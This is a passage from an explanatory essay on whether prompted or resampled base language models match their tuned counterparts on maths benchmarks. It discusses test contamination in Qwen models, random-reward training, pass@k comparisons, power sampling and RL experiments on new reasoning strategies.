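A model could remember a question without remembering its solution, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6 per cent of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 72.2 per cent of the complete ones. Llama's base model is not a useful comparison because it solved only 1.6 per cent of the complete problems in the same setup, and 2.4 per cent of the truncated ones. The tuned Llama is a better comparison. It solved 15.0 per cent of the truncated problems and 43.6 per cent of the complete ones, so some truncated problems can evidently be answered without their endings,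 or Llama has seen a few of them too.

Tuned Qwen models reproduced less memorized text than their base models. The tuned Qwen3-14B completed 7.4 per cent of the MATH-500 problems exactly, compared with 43.6 per cent for its base model. Tuning may have made the model less likely to continue a user's question while leaving the memorized text in its weights. Since the tuned model starts from the base model's weights, leaked problems could raise both models' scores.

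### Does contamination explain the gains?

To find out why training with random rewards had raised Qwen's MATH-500 scores, Wu, Zhang and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on some of them. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, while random rewards gave small, unstable gains or none. The researchers concluded that the earlier MATH-500 gains came mainly from retrieving memorised answers.

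But the new problems also differ from MATH-500 in requiring long decimal calculations, with answers such as 8586.00036544592. Wu, Zhang and colleagues had to give partial credit for near misses to make training work. Random rewards could therefore have failed on these problems for reasons unrelated to memory.

Wu, Wang and colleagues replied with a different explanation in *Mirage or Method?* (2025), presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. They confirmed that Qwen2.5-7B completes truncated MATH-500 problems, but argued that weak or wrong rewards help whenever a model can already solve the task within several attempts. They call this existing ability model-task alignment and measure it by pass@k.

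Their best evidence comes from Operation, part of the KOR-Bench reasoning test. Neither Qwen nor Llama could complete any of its truncated problems exactly, yet both had high pass@k scores. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on Operation from 27.2 to 53.6 per cent, and correct rewards raised it to 82.4. On Cipher, where the model was weak, random rewards lowered the score from 4.8 to 3.6 per cent, while correct rewards raised it to 20.4.

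So a weak training signal can bring out an ability without any leaked test problems. Memory could still explain part of the gain on MATH-500, where the problems did leak. The starting score on MATH-500 also looks too low. Wu, Wang and colleagues measured 40.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, but Wu, Zhang and colleagues got 67.6 per cent from the same base model when they prompted it with only the question. Training with random rewards raised the score only to 57.5 per cent, which is still below 67.6, so learning a suitable answer format could account for the whole improvement.

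Neither study tested fixed openings, but model-task alignment probably applies to them too, since an opening helped Olmo mostly by making it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

### Which prompting results are exposed

Contamination can distort a comparison even if the base and tuned models were trained on the same problems. Suppose both have memorised the answers to a fifth of a test, but a poor template stops the base model from using them, and it scores 40 per cent on both the memorised problems and the rest. With a better prompt, it solves all the memorised problems and 55 per cent of the rest, while the tuned model solves all the memorised problems and 70 per cent of the rest. The better prompt closes half the gap on the unfamiliar problems. On the whole test, however, the base model's score rises from 40 to 64 per cent and the tuned model scores 76, so the prompt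 appears to close 67 per cent of the gap.

This may have happened in the template comparisons with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that a chat template lowered the model's accuracy on complete MATH-500 problems from 72.2 to 50.6 per cent. The drop was larger on problems cut off at 60 per cent, from 53.6 to 20.2 per cent. Part of the lost accuracy may therefore be lost recall, although the template also marks the truncated question as finished, which discourages the model from completing it.

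Recall of test problems could also have inflated the fixed-opening results for Qwen3-14B on MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024. But "Alright" also nearly tripled the model's score on AIME 2025, none of whose problems it could complete from memory. Recall is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, even though that test has only 30 problems. The study of "Alright" on 120 AIME problems used the Qwen3-4B base model, which completed 16.7 per cent of the truncated AIME 2024 problems exactly. Only a quarter of the problems in that study came from 2025.

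Three of the eight pairs in Munjal and colleagues' MATH-500 comparison are Qwen3 models. The Meta Prompting result comes from Qwen-72B. Wu, Zhang and colleagues did not test that model, but they cite earlier work that found signs that tests had leaked into the training data of early Qwen models.

Olmo 3 seems less likely to have seen the test problems in training. Ettinger and colleagues trained its base model with random rewards and saw no gain on any of their benchmarks, which they took as a sign that they had removed test problems from the training data. This evidence is indirect, because Wu, Wang and colleagues' results suggest that random rewards can raise scores without contamination and can fail to raise them for other reasons. Giving Olmo truncated MATH-500 problems would test more directly whether memorisation contributed to its 78 per cent with "Okay".

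## What an equal score shows about underlying ability

When a prompted base model scores as well as its tuned version, it is tempting to conclude that tuning added no reasoning ability. The argument has four steps:

1. The base model's weights did not change.
2. The prompt did not contain the solutions.
3. With that prompt, the base model scored as high as the tuned model.
4. So tuning added no reasoning ability.

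Steps 1 to 3 can all be true, and together they support the modest conclusion that the base model could already solve many of these problems. They don't establish the strong conclusion in step 4, because two models with the same score can differ in how reliably they solve each problem and in how they do on harder tests. There is also experimental evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model strategies it almost never produced before.

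### What the premises establish

Input-only methods don't change the weights, so any ability in the output came from either the weights or the prompt. A fixed opening contributes very little, because picking one out of 500 conveys at most log₂ 500 bits, about as much information as nine yes-or-no answers, and the same opening is used for every problem in the test.

Solved examples can contribute more. In Web of Lies, a BigBenchHard task about who is telling the truth, the usual few-shot prompt shows the model how to keep track of each person in turn. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, found that the model mostly imitated that procedure, and they describe such examples as "teaching" the task. If a base model needs them to match a tuned model, part of the ability may have come from whoever wrote the examples.

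Whether the scores are equal depends on which tuned model and test are used, as it did for Olmo's base model with a fixed opening. Models with equal average scores can also solve different problems. Two models that each solve 75 per cent of a test could have different results on half the problems. And if a model was trained on the test problems, as some Qwen models apparently were, its score may partly reflect recall.

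### Plausible text and correct text

Chan and colleagues object to a more basic assumption, that a base model's output is an attempt at a correct answer. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting likely text, whether or not the text is correct. They compare testing a base model on reasoning to testing a tumour classifier on how well it predicts patients' gender. If the tumour classifier did worse on older patients, that would be weak evidence about a classifier trained to predict gender. In their view, a base model's correct reasoning is also incidental to what it was trained to do.

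Their main example uses two copying mechanisms that earlier researchers had found in language models. The first outputs the name that has appeared only once so far. If a text says that John and Mary went to a store and John gave a bottle to someone, it predicts "Mary" as the recipient. The second repeats whatever followed a word the last time it appeared, so it predicts "Potter" after "Harry" if "Harry Potter" came earlier in the text.

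A model with only these two mechanisms would complete a prompt of two statements and "Therefore," by outputting the name that appeared only once, then copying the words that followed that name. The table shows the result for six prompts.

| First statement | Second statement | Copied conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. | Ann had lunch. | Sam made dinner. | Yes |
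| Either Ann had lunch, or Sam made dinner. | Ann did not have lunch. | Sam made dinner. | Yes |
| Ann had lunch and Sam made dinner. | Ann had lunch. | Sam made dinner. | Yes |
| Ann had lunch if and only if Sam made dinner. | Ann had lunch. | Sam made dinner. | Yes |
| If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. | Sam made dinner. | Ann had lunch. | No |
| Either Ann had lunch, or Sam made dinner. | Sam made dinner. | Ann had lunch. | No |

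Chan and colleagues argue that the same copying produced every conclusion, so it would be wrong to credit the model with logic from the first four rows alone or to diagnose a fallacy from only the last two.

They then tested real models on the two "if" forms. Using 20 pairs of names and 380 pairs of actions, they wrote 7,600 prompts with a valid copied conclusion and 7,600 with an invalid one. They ran 13 base models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and counted how often the output began with exactly the copied conclusion. Most models produced it for most prompts of both forms. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, an exception, usually gave the valid conclusion but rarely the invalid one. But it had not avoided the fallacy. When Chan and colleagues read the outputs of such exceptions, they mostly found other invalid or irrelevant conclusions,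 such as "Ann had dinner".

The results fit the copying account, but Chan and colleagues did not look inside the models to check whether these mechanisms were responsible. They also didn't test tuned models on the same prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that tuning would have helped. The prompts also ended in "Therefore,", which nearly always introduces a conclusion in ordinary writing, so a statement that nothing follows was an unlikely continuation.

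Copying also can't explain high scores on mathematics tests. The answer to the music problem, 1,251, appears nowhere in the question. A model that gets most of MATH-500 right must be doing something that works as calculation, even if its training only rewarded plausible text. Chan and colleagues deliberately take no position on whether language models truly reason, and argue instead about what a test of a base model can show.

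### Does a good prompt remove the problem?

Chan and colleagues respond to three opposing views, including the view that instruction data in pretraining makes the distinction between base and tuned models less clear. They reply that nobody has removed the faulty reasoning from pretraining text. This reply is less convincing for a model like Olmo 3, whose developers selected the mid-training data.

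Another view is that researchers can steer a base model into following instructions while it runs. Chan and colleagues agree and see steering as a possible control for the problem, but they want researchers to show that it has worked. A fixed opening could also serve as a control. Chan and colleagues are warier of solved examples, because a model may copy only the format of the examples or how often each answer occurs in them.

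The third view is that base models' scores are useful because they tend to predict scores after tuning. Chan and colleagues agree that developers can use base models' scores to track progress. But they point out that when a score rises after tuning, it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from better reasoning and how much from better instruction-following.

Olmo's base model solves 78 per cent of MATH-500 after "Okay". Nobody gets that many numerical answers right by accident, so it hardly matters whether the model's output counts as an "attempt". Its wrong answers are harder to interpret, because some of those that ran into the length limit may have drifted away from the problem. The modest conclusion therefore mostly holds despite the objection, at least for problems whose answers are hard to guess or copy.

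### Equal on one attempt, different on many

Pass@1 is an average, and very different models can have the same average. Suppose model A always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the rest, while model B solves every problem half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50 per cent. With five attempts per problem, A still solves 50 per cent and B solves 97 per cent.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem to look for problems that only the RL-trained model could solve. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with RL-trained counterparts, using the same prompt for both and no solved examples. The RL-trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a quantitative reasoning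 test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead after 128 attempts. Two stronger RL-trained models, one of them DAPO-32B, led by nearly 30 points on the first attempt but also lost their lead with more attempts.

In one of Yue and colleagues' training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell. The trained model's less varied output was only part of the reason. When they raised its temperature until its choices were as random as the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model over many attempts.

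They conclude that this kind of training makes existing solutions more likely but does not create new ones. As further evidence, they measured how predictable the RL-trained model's solutions were to the base model. Perplexity, the usual measure, is

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))),

where x is the problem and y_1 to y_T are the tokens of the solution. Lower values mean more predictable text, and the RL-trained model's solutions had low values. This evidence is weak, partly because it comes from only two AIME problems. Perplexity also averages over all the tokens, so a solution can look ordinary even if it depends on a few tokens that the base model would rarely choose. In the token-borrowing experiment on Qwen3-4B, about 4 per cent of the tokens made most of the difference.

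*From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many attempts a base model needs to catch up with its RL-trained counterpart. The study tested the Qwen2.5-7B versions of both on MATH-500 with 24 decoding settings, and each comparison gave the two models the same setting and number of attempts. The base model never caught up with one, two or four attempts. With eight attempts it caught up in 2 of the 24 settings, and with 16 attempts in 13.

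Sun and colleagues also fitted a rule for the number of base-model attempts that gives the same pass@k as N_RL attempts from the trained model:

N_base ≈ α · N_RL^β.

For MATH-500, Sun and colleagues set β at 0.6, so doubling the trained model's attempts multiplies the number the base model needs by about 1.5. For GPQA and an instruction-following test, β is 1, so the base model needs twice as many. The rule's predictions were off by 3.4 points on average across four tests. A simpler rule, based on always taking the base model's most likely token, was off by 3.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they extended the first rule to more attempts, its average error on AIME rose to 12.5 points. The counts for the 24 settings are therefore better evidence than the rule. Sun and colleagues add that matching scores do not mean the trained model searches internally, and that they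 tested mainly one training recipe.

### Lucky guesses

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts gives the correct answer, even by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 0.1 per cent of the problems in one attempt, but 23 per cent in 256 attempts and 64 per cent in 1,024. Models do not guess at random, but a base model's lead at very large k could still come partly from luck.

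Yue and colleagues read models' solutions to check whether correct answers came from sound reasoning or lucky guesses. They looked at GSM8K problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5 per cent of its attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, leaving out one unclear case, the figures were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained one. Base models also caught up with trained models on programming tests, where a guess almost never passes every check.

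*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that reinforcement learning does encourage correct reasoning. It introduces CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. An 8-billion-parameter language model judges each solution several times. The paper reports that base models frequently reach correct answers through flawed reasoning, which inflates their ordinary pass@k.

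The two findings are compatible because a base model can reach many of its correct answers by bad reasoning and still produce at least one sound solution to most of the problems it solves. The hand check is more reliable than a small model's judgement, but it covered only about 30 problems. The base models' lead remains uncertain for the hardest problems and the largest numbers of attempts.

### Changing the sampling and keeping the prompt

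Methods that change how researchers pick a base model's tokens aren't input-only, but they give further evidence of what the unchanged weights can do.

In chain-of-thought decoding, Wang and Zhou generated a continuation from each of the ten most likely first tokens and kept the answer with the highest confidence. They measured confidence as the difference in probability between the two most likely candidates for each token of the answer, averaged over the answer. In one problem, a man buys 16 glasses at $5 each, but every second glass costs 60 per cent of that price. The most likely continuation was "$60.00", with a confidence of 0.03. The tenth continuation worked through the steps and reached the correct answer, $64, with a confidence of 0.99.

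This raised the GSM8K score of Google's PaLM 2-L base model from 34.8 to 63.2 per cent, close to the tuned version's 67.8. But tuned models can also gain from the method. For Mistral-7B, it raised the base model's score from 9.9 to 25.1 per cent and the tuned model's from 31.2 to 38.2. The method helped less on harder tasks. When PaLM 2-L had to keep track of a coin over two possible flips, its score rose from 70 to 94 per cent, but with four possible flips, its score rose only from 48 to 55.

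Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed power sampling, which favours complete answers with a high probability. If p(x) is the base model's probability of writing the whole answer x, the method is designed to draw answers in proportion to p(x)^α, with α set to 4. Lowering the temperature, by contrast, sharpens each choice of token separately.

Suppose an answer can begin with A, which leads to one completion with probability 0.4, or with B, which leads to three completions with probability 0.2 each. With α = 2, lowering the temperature gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 0.6² = 0.36, so it favours B. Power sampling gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so it favours A, which leads to the most probable complete answer.

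Nobody can compute p(x)^α for every possible answer, so the method approximates it. It repeatedly picks a random point in the text so far, rewrites everything after that point, and uses the probabilities of the two versions to decide whether to keep the change. On MATH-500 this took almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the method up to 12.6 times faster by concentrating the rewriting where the model is uncertain. With this version, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 75.8 per cent on MATH-500.

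The table gives MATH-500 scores in per cent. Zhang and colleagues, who had tested "Alright" on AIME, also tried power sampling. Their ordinary sampling already used a temperature of 0.6, and their low-temperature scores are from a temperature of zero.

| Base model | Tested by | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | RL-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Karan and Du | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
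| Qwen2.5-7B | Karan and Du | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Zhang and colleagues | 71.1 | 71.8 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Zhang and colleagues | 76.0 | 74.6 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Zhang and colleagues | 46.2 | 46.8 | 49.7 | 59.3 |

In Karan and Du's tests, power sampling closed about 87 per cent of the gap for both models. But lowering the temperature alone closed 67 per cent for one and 54 per cent for the other, so much of the improvement came from fixing a poor baseline. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, where the baseline was better, power sampling closed only 18 to 27 per cent. Their RL-trained models were probably also stronger, since they were trained on harder problems.

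Power sampling did not consistently improve either Qwen3 model's score on AIME. It nearly doubled the share of answers with no final result, from 12.2 to 22.4 per cent, and the share that ended in repetition, from 6.7 to 13.1 per cent. The method may therefore work poorly on long solutions. If so, its failure on AIME would be weak evidence that the base model lacks the ability.

### Can training build a new strategy?

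With a released model, it is hard to tell whether a strategy is new or was just rare before training. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an invented rewriting game. The game's rules replace a letter with a string, such as b with dff, and a player can also apply them in reverse. The pretraining text showed only one rule at a time.

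During reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens, and its reward depended only on the format and the final letter. On harder levels, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens, so the model needed shortcuts. For example, if ae reduces to c and bc reduces to a, a valid shortcut is to reduce bae directly to a.

The pretrained model solved none of the 32 test problems on the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems on those levels within 16 attempts, although none of its training problems had been that hard. The researchers knew every rule, so they could check each step. Valid shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training, and by about 12,500 they were more common than single-rule reductions.

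Training only on the model's own successful attempts worked less well and produced many invalid shortcuts, probably because an attempt can contain a bad step and still end with the right letter. Reinforcement learning also uses the failed attempts, so it makes steps common in failures less likely.

Reinforcement learning reliably produced shortcuts only if the pretraining text had contained long runs of reductions. When the text had a similar number of reductions but in shorter runs, far fewer shortcuts appeared. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning builds the procedures from components that the base model supplies.

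They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B and logic circuits. They gave the gates meaningless names and first fine-tuned the model to remove one gate at a time. On four levels where removing gates one at a time exceeded the token limit, the RL-trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts. The fine-tuned starting model rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts. On 7 of 9 circuits, the RL-trained model also correctly used a shortcut that nobody had demonstrated and that training had never required. It replaced "X or (Y xor Y)" with X, which is valid because "Y xor Y" is always false.

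This is the clearest evidence against the strong conclusion, but the starting models couldn't solve the harder problems within the token limit and might have solved many of them with a higher limit. Reinforcement learning therefore taught the models a shorter method, and nobody tested whether a prompt with an example of a shortcut would have done the same. The experiment shows that training can create strategies, but not how often this happens in ordinary training on mathematics.

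### Problems that give no reward

Reinforcement learning has difficulty with problems that a model never solves. In a common version, the weight given to attempt i depends on how its reward r_i compares with those of the other attempts at the same problem:

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / (σ + ε),

where r̄ is the mean reward, σ is the standard deviation and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If one of eight attempts is correct, its weight is about 2.6 and each wrong attempt has a weight of about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the rewards teach the model nothing about that problem.

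Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to overcome this. They found problems that a model solved only after many attempts, or not at all within 256, and fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them. They then ran reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty, and repeated the whole process three times. Across five starting models and three mathematics tests, their method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

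At least three of the five starting models were already tuned, and the teacher's solutions may account for part of the gain. Yue and colleagues also found that a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved clearly more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. So even if ordinary reinforcement learning added nothing, tuning would still add something to models such as Olmo 3 Think, whose training included long solutions from stronger models.

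Longer reinforcement learning may also make a difference. According to Sun and colleagues, *ProRL* (2025) reports that models given prolonged training solved tasks that the base model did not solve even with many attempts. Sun and colleagues did not test training of that length, and Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would change their result.

The distinction between new and existing abilities is partly a matter of degree. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises the chance for each step to 95 per cent, the model will solve the problem 36 per cent of the time. In practice, nobody could have obtained that solution from the base model, although one could say that training only made an existing solution more likely.

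### What a low score shows

A low score with a particular prompt doesn't prove that a base model lacks an ability. The base version of PaLM 2-L scored 34.8 per cent on GSM8K when Wang and Zhou gave it only the question in a plain question-and-answer format. When they added an instruction to reason step by step, it scored 75.1 per cent with one answer per problem. The tuned version scored 67.8 per cent without that instruction.

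More attempts alone do not solve this problem. If a model fails a test question 1,024 times in a row, its chance of success per attempt is very probably below 0.3 per cent, but only for that prompt and those sampling settings. For the version of Olmo that solved almost nothing after "Okay", sampling more answers after that word would have been a poor way to find out how well it did after "Chicken".

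A low score is better evidence of a missing ability if the model fails with many different prompts and its outputs are readable, complete attempts at the problem. Researchers can also fine-tune the model on a few examples that contain little new mathematics. If its score then rises sharply, as Qwen2.5-32B's did after training on twenty long solutions, the model probably already had the ability and the prompt had failed to bring it out. If the score stays low, the ability may be missing, though an untried prompt or a different set of examples could still reveal it.
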